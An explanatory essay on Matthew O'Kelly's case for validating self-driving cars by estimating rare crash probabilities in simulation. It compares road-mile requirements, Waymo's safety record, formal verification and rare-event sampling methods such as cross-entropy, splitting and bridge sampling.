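# Matthew O'Kelly's case for estimating crash probability in simulation to validate self-driving systems

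## What does O'Kelly want to measure, and why does he think road miles cannot supply it?

Matthew O'Kelly is an engineer who studies how to judge whether a self-driving vehicle is safe enough for public roads. He and several co-authors argue that driving the vehicle many miles and counting its crashes, the obvious method, takes too long to inform that judgment before the vehicle goes into service. They also argue that mathematical proof, the traditional tool for safety-critical software, is not workable for a whole learned driving system in open traffic. They propose using simulation to estimate the probability of a dangerous event, with statistical methods designed for very rare events.

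Before turning to probability, O'Kelly worked on formal proof, publishing papers in 2016 and 2017 on tools for checking driving plans. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, set out the probabilistic approach. O'Kelly wrote it with Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi at Stanford and Russ Tedrake at MIT. A second NeurIPS paper, with Sinha, Tedrake and Duchi, offered a more efficient estimator in 2020. O'Kelly's doctoral thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, *Accelerated Risk Assessment And Domain Adaptation For Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), combines this work with research on tenth-scale racing cars.

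O'Kelly, Sinha and Justin Norden also founded a company, Trustworthy AI, which sold software for finding failures in a customer's own simulator and ranking them. Its home page listed O'Kelly as chief technology officer and Duchi and Tedrake as advisers. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, bought it in 2021, according to *Aman Sinha*, a career profile on The Org. O'Kelly has since published from Waymo. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022), Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, including O'Kelly and Sinha, predicted how difficult a driving situation is from data that a self-driving fleet had collected. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), Schumann, Engström and colleagues, including O'Kelly, modelled how people brake and swerve to avoid a crash.

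### The failure probability

In a simulated drive, the vehicle under test, or ego vehicle, is on a highway. Everything else about the drive (the weather, where the other cars start, how fast they go, how aggressive their drivers are) is a single random draw, X, from a probability distribution P₀. This base distribution is meant to represent ordinary traffic.

When the drive ends, a function f, the safety measure, turns it into one number, lower for a more dangerous drive. The standard choice of O'Kelly and colleagues is the smallest time-to-collision during the drive, where time-to-collision means the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current motion. A car doing 30 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car doing 20, has a time-to-collision of two seconds. Suppose the car in front brakes and the figure falls to 0.8 seconds before the ego vehicle slows enough to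 recover. Then f(X) is 0.8. Now pick a threshold γ, say one second, and that drive counts as a failure. The failure probability is

p_γ = P₀( f(X) ≤ γ ),

which here means the share of drives, in the mix that ordinary traffic would produce, where the ego vehicle comes within a second of a collision. If that happens in 3 drives out of 100,000, p_γ is 0.00003.

This is a probability per simulated drive, and in the example it is the probability of a near miss. Converting it to crashes per mile also requires the length of the drive and a threshold set at actual contact. The number is only as good as P₀, as O'Kelly and colleagues point out.

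The definition treats the ego vehicle only in terms of its behaviour. The testing is black-box, meaning that the simulator feeds the vehicle camera images and range data, the vehicle returns driving commands, and the tester needs no model of what happens in between. O'Kelly and colleagues test this way because faults often occur at badly specified interfaces between components, where tests of the separate parts would miss them, and because manufacturers increasingly use hardware and software whose internals they can't model.

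O'Kelly wants to measure how often dangerous events happen, whoever causes them, rather than whether the car ever does anything wrong. In the thesis, he imagines a robotaxi that is never legally liable for an accident, but that another car rear-ends every day at the same four-way stop. The robotaxi would do perfectly on a test of blame, but nobody would want to ride in it. So O'Kelly treats frequent dangerous events as the ones developers have to fix.

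### How many miles a road test needs

A fleet on real roads meets real traffic, so counting its crashes would estimate this kind of probability without a model of other drivers. The problem is the number of miles needed, which Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute. The 2018 paper relies on their result.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. If a fleet drives n miles and nobody dies, one can claim with confidence C that its true rate is no higher than F, provided n is large enough that (1 − F)ⁿ has shrunk to 1 − C. Solving for n gives

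n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F,

where the last step works because ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny. US roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3. Divide, and the answer is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years.

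That requirement is lenient because it assumes the fleet never kills anyone. A single death during the test raises it to roughly 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet must accumulate (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. To show that the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, testers must distinguish a rate of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles from one of 1.09. If that difference were real, they would have an even chance of detecting it after five billion miles and an 80% chance after 11 billion.

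Miles needed at 95% confidence, from Kalra and Paddock:

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than this, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on it, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

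Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and called for supplementing road testing with other methods, including simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies. They warned that uncertainty would remain even with these methods.

O'Kelly objects to the danger of road testing as well as the wait. The 2018 paper opens with the complaint that real-world testing endangers the public. The thesis calls road evaluation "expensive, slow, and dangerous" and counts at least half a dozen deaths in crashes of automated vehicles by 2021. It also points out that the better the driving system, the harder it is to estimate its risk. This is because F is in the denominator of the formula, so halving the crash rate doubles the miles required.

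Software updates add to the problem, because the calculation treats every mile as evidence about one unchanging system. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, calls "invariance of everything" the best possible case, because all the evidence collected is then certainly relevant. The same contributor complains that Kalra and Paddock reason as if nothing were known about a car except its mileage. A developer has taken many precautions before the first drive, so the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. That seems right, and it means that not every system needs 275 million miles. It also makes the earlier evidence more important, and a simulated failure probability could be part of what is produced before the car goes anywhere.

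None of this means O'Kelly opposes road tests. He was an advising author on *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robot arms that calls real-world evaluation the gold standard. For self-driving cars, the paper's reason is that the real distribution of environments is difficult to model in a simulator.

### What the driverless record can show now

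When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles, with trained operators behind the wheel. That project became Waymo, which now reports about 271 million miles with no human driver through June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo (2026) put the total at a little over 220 million at the end of March, so the fleet added roughly 50 million miles in three months.

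That is plenty for several outcomes. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (55 fewer), 82% fewer in which any airbag deployed (357 fewer), and 82% fewer with any injury (841 fewer). These reductions are too large to be luck. They imply that the fleet had about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, about 78 airbag crashes instead of 435, and about 185 injury crashes instead of a little over 1,000.

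Whether the comparison is fair is still debatable. The figures are the company's own, although some of the work has been peer reviewed. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison over 56 million driverless miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives its main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, provided an outside check. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers in the same places. In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human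 drivers. This may not mean much, because a single city's rate rests on fewer miles, but a good overall average can hide poor results in one city.

The human crash data used for comparison are also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, which would make human drivers look safer than they are if left uncorrected. Waymo's cars also drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, according to Quartz (2026), so their record is little evidence of how they would perform on a snowy rural highway.

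Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to show with 95% confidence that its fleet has a lower death rate than the human benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's fleet had had none, confidence that it was safer than the benchmark would fall just short of 95%. If it had had one, the evidence would be much weaker, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have one or none about one time in five. The benchmark is also a poor fit, since it covers every kind of road in the country. Waymo's own comparison puts deaths in the same category as serious injuries and does not test them separately.

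Road miles could settle the question of deaths sooner than the 2016 figures suggest. Detecting a 20% improvement takes eleven billion miles, but detecting a larger one takes far fewer. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the national rate, in line with its record on injuries, the fleet would need about 580 million miles for a better than 80% chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers, according to an exact calculation for small counts. At its spring 2026 pace, the fleet would reach that total in about a year and a half. The claim that road miles can't settle the question within a human lifetime was reasonable for a fleet of 100 cars, but it no longer holds for a very large fleet with a very good record.

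But Waymo had none of those 271 million miles of evidence when it had to decide whether to send out its first driverless car, and all of them put driverless cars among the public. A competitor with a different system has to start from zero, and Waymo faces the same problem each time it changes its software. Suppose its injury rate is about 14 per 100 million miles, 82% below Kalra and Paddock's human rate of 77, and a new version cuts it by another 20%. By their formula, confirming that improvement would take about 890 million miles, compared with 161 million for a 20% reduction from the human rate. At the 2026 pace, that is more than four years of driving, all of it on a version that Waymo's engineers would presumably have replaced long before.

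## Why not prove that the system is safe?

A proof would avoid the mileage problem. Formal verification starts from a mathematical model of a system and a specification of exactly what the system must never do. The verifier either proves that no execution of the model violates the specification or produces a counterexample, which is an execution that does. Chip designers have used the method successfully.

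O'Kelly has two objections to relying on proofs of safety for self-driving cars. First, nobody can specify precisely enough what the car must never do. Second, even with a perfect specification, checking a whole driving system is too hard computationally.

### Defining fault

A safety specification can't simply require that a self-driving car never collide with anything, because other drivers can hit any car, however well it drives. O'Kelly gives the example of a driver going the wrong way. If the traffic model includes one, engineers know in advance that the verifier will return a counterexample, and they learn nothing from it about how good their car is. If the model leaves wrong-way drivers out, the proof doesn't cover them. This problem rarely arises with a caged factory robot or a 747's autopilot, because their surroundings are predictable and easy to observe. A specification for open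 roads has to define fault and forbid only the crashes that are the car's own fault.

O'Kelly and colleagues doubt that anyone can completely prove that a self-driving system is safe. Suppose a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind it, with no further consequences. Whether that was correct depends on how much the car endangered people nearby and on whether the specification forbids running red lights. An engineer can add an exception for runaway trucks, but there will be other exceptions, and people will disagree about them. Even under a perfect definition of fault, a robotaxi that other cars rear-end every day would pass if it was never to blame.

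Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, made the best-known attempt at a definition. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) agree with O'Kelly that absolute safety is impossible. A car boxed in on a highway can't stop the cars around it from swerving into it, and a rule against ever being boxed in "amounts to staying in the parking lot". They propose instead to prove that the car never causes a crash. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety, turns the legal duty of care into five rules: do not hit someone from behind; do not cut in recklessly; right of way is given, not taken; be careful where visibility is limited; and if you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

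Each rule becomes mathematics. For the first, take a car travelling at speed v_r behind another at speed v_f. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at some maximum rate b_max. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and may be accelerating at a rate of up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

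or zero if that comes out negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

The proof is by induction. While the gap is safe, there is no collision. When it becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond within ρ and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula guarantees that it won't hit the front car in the meantime, and the same argument then applies again. The car can also work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, so the calculation stays manageable as traffic gets heavier.

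But the guarantee depends on b_max, the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 5 or more. The safe gap is 55 metres if the front car never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, 66 metres if it might brake at 10, and 111 metres if it might stop instantly. A cautious assumption makes the car undrivable in normal traffic, but with a less cautious one the proof doesn't cover some real drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. The engineering association IEEE has since published a standard, IEEE 2846 (2022), on the minimum assumptions about other road users that such safety models must consider.

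Responsibility-sensitive safety is a serious answer to the specification objection because it replaces arguments about blame with a few numbers that a regulator can debate in public. Its definition still has problems. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that once the model includes delays, two cars can disagree about when the situation became dangerous, and it isn't obvious that every accident has such a moment. The larger gap is that the model doesn't include how often a driver in front brakes harder than b_max, or how often other cars will hit one that follows all five rules. O'Kelly wants to measure these frequencies, and he and his colleagues suggest that responsibility-sensitive safety could itself serve as the safety measure f in their simulations.

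### Two experiments with a verifier

The computational objection is that exhaustive verification is largely undecidable for hybrid systems such as self-driving cars, which move continuously but also make discrete decisions, such as whether to stay in a lane or change lanes. This means that no algorithm can give the right answer for all such systems. Practical tools solve a narrower problem. For example, dReach checks only a limited time ahead and works to a numerical tolerance, δ. A result of "safe" means that no crash is possible in the model within that time, while "δ-unsafe" means that a disturbance of size δ could lead to a crash.

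O'Kelly tried this with Houssam Abbas, Shinpei Kato, Shin'ichi Shiraishi, Sicun Gao and Rahul Mangharam, and his thesis reports the results. They had good reason to want a proof, because simulating a grid of scenarios could miss a crash between the grid points and would take too long. With two cars, seven variables for each car and only ten values for each variable, running a ten-second simulation of every combination in real time would take 30 million years.

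In the first experiment, the ego vehicle comes up behind a slower car and changes lanes to pass it. In 30.8 seconds, dReach found that the ego vehicle would clip the other car's rear bumper if that car stopped suddenly while the ego vehicle had a poor estimate of its own position. The researchers increased the distance at which the lane change begins from 15 metres to 20, and assumed a sideways position error of at most 5 centimetres instead of 10. dReach then proved the manoeuvre safe in 373.9 seconds.

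But the proof only assumed the better sensing. The model contained no cameras or neural networks, and represented perception only as a range of possible errors. O'Kelly considers this unavoidable, because nobody has a usable formal model of how a street scene becomes an image and how a large network interprets it. The proof therefore shows that the car is safe if its perception is accurate to within 5 centimetres, but not that its perception is that accurate.

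In the second experiment, the ego vehicle stops at a stop sign at a T-junction, then turns right onto a road where traffic doesn't have to stop. The researchers also used S-TaLiRo, a falsification tool, which searches for any one failure and doesn't try to prove that there are none. In the first crashes it found, the other car accelerated into the back of the ego vehicle. The researchers decided that these shouldn't count and changed the scenario to end before they could happen. So the specification objection applied even in a model with just two cars, and the eventual proof of safety depended on the researchers' judgment about blame.

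S-TaLiRo then found a real fault, in which the ego vehicle failed to yield to an accelerating car. S-TaLiRo produced many variants of this crash in 8 seconds, while dReach took about 84 seconds to find one. The researchers made the ego vehicle wait for a larger gap, and dReach proved the new design safe in 42 seconds. With more uncertainty about the other car's motion, the proof took 542 seconds. Versions with more vehicles or a wider range of starting conditions all timed out. O'Kelly once let a verification run continue for over a month without progress.

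The successful proofs ran on an ordinary laptop. A bigger computer would do better, but it might not do much better, because the work can grow exponentially with the number of decision modes in the car's controller. The experiments are stronger evidence against this kind of exhaustive search than against proof in general. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, written in the hybrid-systems theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars obeying responsibility-sensitive safety do not collide in the direction of travel. A theorem prover works by logical argument, so undecidability in general doesn't rule out a proof for one well-chosen set of rules. But the rules of responsibility-sensitive safety are far simpler than a complete driving system.

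### Why finding failures is not enough

Falsification avoids much of this difficulty. S-TaLiRo only has to run the system, measure how close each run came to violating the specification, and search for runs that come closer. The tests can therefore use the real driving software, including its neural networks. O'Kelly kept this black-box approach in all his later work on testing.

O'Kelly has two complaints about searching for failures. If the search ends without finding one, the engineers don't know whether the car is safe or whether they stopped too soon. If it finds one, they don't know how likely it is. A crash that would happen once in a thousand drives looks the same in the results as one that would happen once in ten billion. Some failure always exists in city traffic, so engineers learn little about whether the car is fit for the road by finding another. Verification doesn't show how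 likely a failure is either. In the T-junction model, the other car could start anywhere from 8 to 60 metres away, and the model didn't include how common each distance was. O'Kelly therefore asked how probable a failure is instead of whether one exists.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tried to make the search more rigorous in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They also consider it virtually impossible to verify a whole driving system from a model. They divide driving into three situations: following a road, merging, and crossing a junction. For each one, they use the car's braking and acceleration to calculate the tightest starting conditions in which a safe course of action still exists, and they test the autopilot there. Because the autopilot has a way to avoid crashing in these tests, this also deals with much of the problem of fault. They found accidents,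 software failures and traffic violations in four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and those of the Carla and LGSVL simulators. Most of the accidents happened because the autopilot overestimated what the car could do when it switched from approaching a junction cautiously to crossing it.

Li and colleagues argue that random simulation would easily miss such failures, because they occur only at particular combinations of position and speed. They also warn that a system can beat human drivers on average and still fail where a human would succeed. Both points count against relying on a single overall probability. But their method doesn't measure how often critical situations arise, and it assumes that an autopilot that passes the hardest cases will also pass the easier ones. O'Kelly's T-junction example gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because the failures in 1,000 simulated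 runs were scattered among the safe runs rather than gathered at the extremes, even though the controller was a simple set of hand-written rules.

### A verified controller outside its proof

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, tested what happens to a proof when conditions change slightly. They used MountainCar, a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Other researchers had built a small neural-network controller for it and proved that it would score above 90 from any starting position in a given range, provided the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting velocity instead. In 50 million simulations, the controller scored 90 or less with a probability of 1.6 in 100,000. (They ran this many to have a reliable figure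 against which to check their own faster method, bridge sampling.)

The proof was correct, but it applied only to a car at rest. No verifier would have produced the failure rate of 1.6 in 100,000, and an engineer needs a figure like that to decide whether the gap in the proof matters. The result doesn't discredit verification, though, because a controller that fails this rarely outside the conditions of its proof is arguably robust, and failure here meant a low score in a toy problem.

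A simulated probability has a similar weakness. If heavy braking becomes more common than the base distribution assumes, the estimate is out of date, but a proof that covers heavy braking remains valid. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore call verification complementary to their approach, and they value verified subsystems as evidence that the car should drive safely even if traffic differs from the model.

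### AI-written proofs

Proofs have become much easier to produce since O'Kelly's experiments. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. It also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) had argued that AI suits this work because a small, trusted program checks every proof. If the AI writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the AI tries again.

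This progress could weaken the computational objection. If AI can write proofs about real code, engineers may no longer have to simplify a car's planning software so drastically before verifying it. AI could also extend the theorem proving that worked for responsibility-sensitive safety. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that Claude's proofs cover only particular entry points to the code, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of the processor and operating system. The proofs do not involve moving vehicles or other drivers.

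Making proofs easier to produce hardly weakens the specification objection. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, observe in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. Wayne makes a more basic point in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026), that nobody can verify a property without first having one. A useful property is easy to state for a software library, such as that the program must not crash. The equivalent property for a car, that it must not crash, raises the problem of the wrong-way driver again.

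Both objections apply to perception networks. In 2018 O'Kelly and colleagues wrote that verification could not handle state-of-the-art networks. Tools have since improved, and α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, can handle some networks with millions of parameters. O'Kelly and colleagues also wrote that verification mostly checked whether a network's answer stays the same when an image changes very slightly. But on the road, the answer often should change when the scene does, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. To prove that a network always detects this, an engineer would first need a formal definition of which images contain a pedestrian, which nobody has.

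## How can a very small crash probability be estimated, and how well did it work?

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw drives at random from the base distribution, simulate them and count the failures. This is naive Monte Carlo. If p is the true probability and N the number of drives, the typical error as a fraction of p is

√( (1 − p) / (N p) ),

so a relative error of e takes about N = 1/(p e²) drives. Suppose a car fails once in 100,000 drives and its engineers want an error of 10%. They need 10 million drives, which will contain about 100 failures. If each simulation takes a minute, that is 19 years of computing on one machine.

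Road testing has the same problem, but in a simulator engineers can choose which drives to run. O'Kelly and his co-authors run more of the dangerous drives, then correct their estimate of the crash probability to account for the extra ones.

### Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

In importance sampling, engineers draw drives from a new distribution, P_θ, in which dangerous drives are more common. They weight each drive by its probability density in ordinary traffic, p₀(x), divided by its density in the new distribution, p_θ(x). The estimate is

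p̂ = (1/N) Σ [ p₀(Xᵢ) / p_θ(Xᵢ) ] · 1{ f(Xᵢ) ≤ γ },

where the last term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the car in front brakes hard in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary drives, the ego vehicle fails in 1 of every 100 of those, and it never fails otherwise. The failure probability is 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 ordinary drives would contain about one failure. If the car in front instead brakes hard in half of the drives, the same number of drives will contain about 500 failures, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is still 1 in 100,000 (500 × 0.002 / 100,000), but its error is now about 4.5%.

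The perfect P_θ would be ordinary traffic restricted to the drives that fail. Every weight would then equal p_γ, and a single drive would give the exact answer. But nobody can write down that distribution without already knowing p_γ. The cross-entropy method looks for an approximation to it:

1. Simulate a batch of drives from the current sampling distribution.
2. Keep the most dangerous few, such as the worst 1%, even if none of them counts as a failure yet.
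3. Weight those drives by p₀/p_θ, as above, and find the member of a chosen family of distributions that fits them best. In practice the fit also gives some weight to the current distribution, so that the sampler doesn't jump too far.
4. Repeat with the new distribution. Its worst 1% should be closer to real failures.

After the last round, the engineers keep the distribution whose worst drives were the most dangerous and draw a fresh sample from it to estimate the crash probability.

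### The I-80 experiment

O'Kelly and colleagues tried this in 2018 on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, where the car being tested shared the road with five others. The sampler could change the vehicles' starting positions, headings and speeds, along with 404 numbers in the neural network that drove the other cars. They put the total at about 500 dimensions, far more than in earlier uses of the method on driving. They tested two driving systems, one relying on lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers) and one steering from camera images.

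O'Kelly and his colleagues limited how far the sampler could move from ordinary traffic, both to keep the other drivers realistic and because the weights become numerically unstable in so many dimensions. Within those limits, the sampler learned to box in the ego vehicle and to speed up the cars behind it by 20%. It produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous drives as naive sampling for the lidar system, and up to 18 times as many for the vision system. The headline figure for the improvement over naive sampling is 2 to 20 times.

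These drives were dangerous, but not necessarily crashes. The simulator measured time-to-collision from the centre of the ego vehicle, so it stayed above zero even in a crash. The example videos include a crash that scored 0.56 seconds and a drive without a crash that scored 0.23. The experiment's thresholds, from 0.14 to 0.25 seconds, therefore don't separate crashes from near misses. They also catch sideswipes more readily than front or rear collisions, because sideswipes score lower.

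O'Kelly and colleagues also claimed a speedup of 10 to 300P over road testing, where P is the number of processors. Most of this comes from computing power, since simulations ran up to 30P times faster than real time. At the top of the range, that leaves a factor of about 10 for the sampling method. The factor of P applies only in comparison with one car, since a fleet of P cars would also collect miles P times faster.

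The sampling method appears to contribute less once the drives used for learning are counted. For the lidar system at a threshold of 0.14 seconds, 100,000 drives from the sampler learned by the cross-entropy method gave a failure probability of 19.8 per million, with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 8.9 per million. Naive sampling with 100,000 drives had a standard error of 14.1 per million. But the learned sampler had already used up to 100 rounds of 5,000 drives to learn. O'Kelly and colleagues don't publish a comparison that includes those 500,000 drives, but one can be calculated from their figures. Their longest naive run, of 1.3 million drives, put the probability at 12.4 per million. With 600,000 drives, the maximum total for the cross-entropy method, naive sampling would have a standard error of √(0.0000124 / 600,000), or about 4.5 per million, which is half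 that of the cross-entropy method.

This is a little harsh, because they used the lidar system to tune the method, and anyone who kept using the sampler would eventually break even. By the same arithmetic, that would take several hundred thousand more drives.

The gain also holds for the vision system, where learning took only 20 rounds of 1,000 drives. (The results table is labeled "non-vision" in its caption but attributed to the vision system in the text.) At a threshold of 0.22 seconds, 50,000 drives from the learned sampler had a standard error of 1.8 per 100,000, compared with 4.6 for naive sampling. Giving naive sampling the extra 20,000 drives would reduce its error only to about 3.9. It would need roughly 180,000 to 340,000 drives to match the learned sampler, depending on which estimate of the probability is right. The learned sampler therefore needs about 2.5 to 5 times fewer drives,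 including those used for learning. At 0.25 seconds, where failures are more common, the learned sampler had the larger error even without counting the learning drives.

A reduction of that size is useful, but estimating the probability of very rare events still takes an impractical number of drives. If a car fails once in 100 million drives, naive sampling needs 10 billion drives for a 10% error, and even a 20-fold reduction leaves 500 million.

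### Multilevel splitting

Splitting makes a rare event manageable by treating it as a series of fairly common ones. Choose thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = γ, each more dangerous than the last. Then

p_γ = P₀(f ≤ L₁) × P₀(f ≤ L₂ | f ≤ L₁) × … × P₀(f ≤ L_K | f ≤ L_{K−1}).

Five levels with a probability of 0.1 each give a combined probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Engineers start with ordinary drives and set the first level so that a tenth of them fall below it. They keep that tenth and copy it until they have a full set again. The copies start out identical, so the engineers make a series of small random changes to each one, rejecting any change that takes the drive back above the level. The new set then represents the drives in ordinary traffic that are at least that dangerous, and the engineers use it to set the next level.

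With N drives at each level, each factor has a squared relative error of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N), or 9/N. If the levels are independent, the squared errors of the five factors add up to 45/N, so a 10% relative error requires N = 4,500. Each small change to a copy requires another simulation. With ten changes per copy at each of the last four levels, the total is about 185,000 simulations, compared with 10 million for naive sampling.

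Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that the estimate is right on average if every refreshed drive is an exact draw from the correct distribution. In practice, the copies go through a limited number of changes and still resemble the drives they came from, so the errors can be much larger.

### What bridge sampling adds

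The method that Sinha and colleagues published in 2020 also works through a series of increasingly dangerous distributions, but without hard cut-offs. A drive that fails keeps its full weight, while one that misses the failure threshold by d has its weight multiplied by e^(−βd). β rises at each stage. If the threshold is 1 second and a drive's closest approach is 1.5 seconds, its weight is multiplied by 0.37 when β is 2 and by 0.007 when β is 10.

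Smooth weights let the method use gradients, which measure how a small change in each starting condition would make the drive more or less dangerous. Sinha and colleagues use them in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves each drive like a ball rolling over a landscape. Pushing every drive directly towards danger would concentrate drives in some places and distort the probabilities, and correcting for this would take a lot of computation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo doesn't need that correction because its motion preserves volume.

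Each stage has a total weight, Z_k, and the failure probability is the product of the ratios between successive totals, multiplied by the share of failures in the final set. To estimate a ratio, bridge sampling compares both stages with a distribution halfway between them:

Z_k / Z_{k−1} = E_{k−1}[ √(ρ_k / ρ_{k−1}) ] / E_k[ √(ρ_{k−1} / ρ_k) ],

where ρ_k is the weighted density at stage k and E_k is an average over its drives. The estimate is accurate only if neighbouring stages overlap. Sinha and colleagues therefore train a neural network to warp each stage into roughly the same bell-shaped distribution. The warping is reversible, so it leaves the totals unchanged, and training the network takes no extra simulations.

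In theory, the gain in efficiency over naive sampling is of order 1/(p log(p)²), which is about 750 when p is 1 in 100,000. This estimate leaves out constant factors and assumes a large set of thoroughly refreshed drives. To measure the actual errors, Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulations on a given problem, between 50,000 and 100,000, and repeated each test ten times. The table gives the square roots of the squared errors they report.

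| Problem | Failure probability | Naive | Splitting | Bridge, no warping | Bridge with warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test function | 3.6 per million | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 16 per million | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 23 per million | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 240 per million | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 25 per million | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
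| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 per million | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

The last two rows show driving systems from other researchers that steer a simulated car round a random track using only images. Their average scores were almost the same, at 903 for AttentionAgentRacer and 899 for the other, but AttentionAgentRacer was more than twice as likely to score 150 or less. An engineer who compared only averages would have no reason to choose the system less likely to score that low. This is good evidence for O'Kelly's view that rare failures need measuring separately, although a low score on an empty track is very different from a crash in traffic.

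It is weaker evidence for the estimator. With an error of 48% or 35%, a single run can't reliably tell the two systems apart at that score, though the average of ten runs would. The full method's squared error was about 5 and 8 times smaller than that of naive sampling on the two racers, far less than the several hundred times that the formula suggests. Nearly all of that gain came from the warping. The simulator didn't supply gradients, so Sinha and colleagues had to approximate them with a statistical model, which may be part of the reason.

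### Failures the sampler never finds

All these methods concentrate on failures they have already found, or on drives that seem to lead towards failure. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) object in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that a sampler can miss an entire group of failures even when its estimated error is small.

A one-dimensional version of their argument shows how. Suppose X comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if X is above 4 or below −4. The failure probability is 6.3 per 100,000, half of it from each side. If the search finds the upper region first, it may centre the sampler on 4. That sampler would draw a value below −4 less than once in a quadrillion tries, so the estimate will settle at 3.2 per 100,000. The calculated error will also be small, because the failures it finds are all consistent with one another. On a highway,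 the two failure regions might be cars cutting in from the left and from the right.

Arief and colleagues showed this on a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions. A cross-entropy sampler with a single peak gave estimates about 50% too low, though the reported error was mostly under 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy sampler with two peaks did well, so the single-peak sampler's error came from the choice of sampler, not from importance sampling itself.

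The 2018 highway sampler also had a single peak in each dimension. Its estimates were lower than the naive ones in seven of the eight published comparisons, using the longest naive run where there was one. In two of them, at thresholds of 0.19 seconds for the lidar system and 0.24 seconds for the vision system, the gap was about 2.5 standard errors. This could be chance, especially since the different thresholds reuse the same drives, but a missed region would produce the same pattern. The sampler's limits offer some protection because they stop it from moving very far from ordinary traffic.

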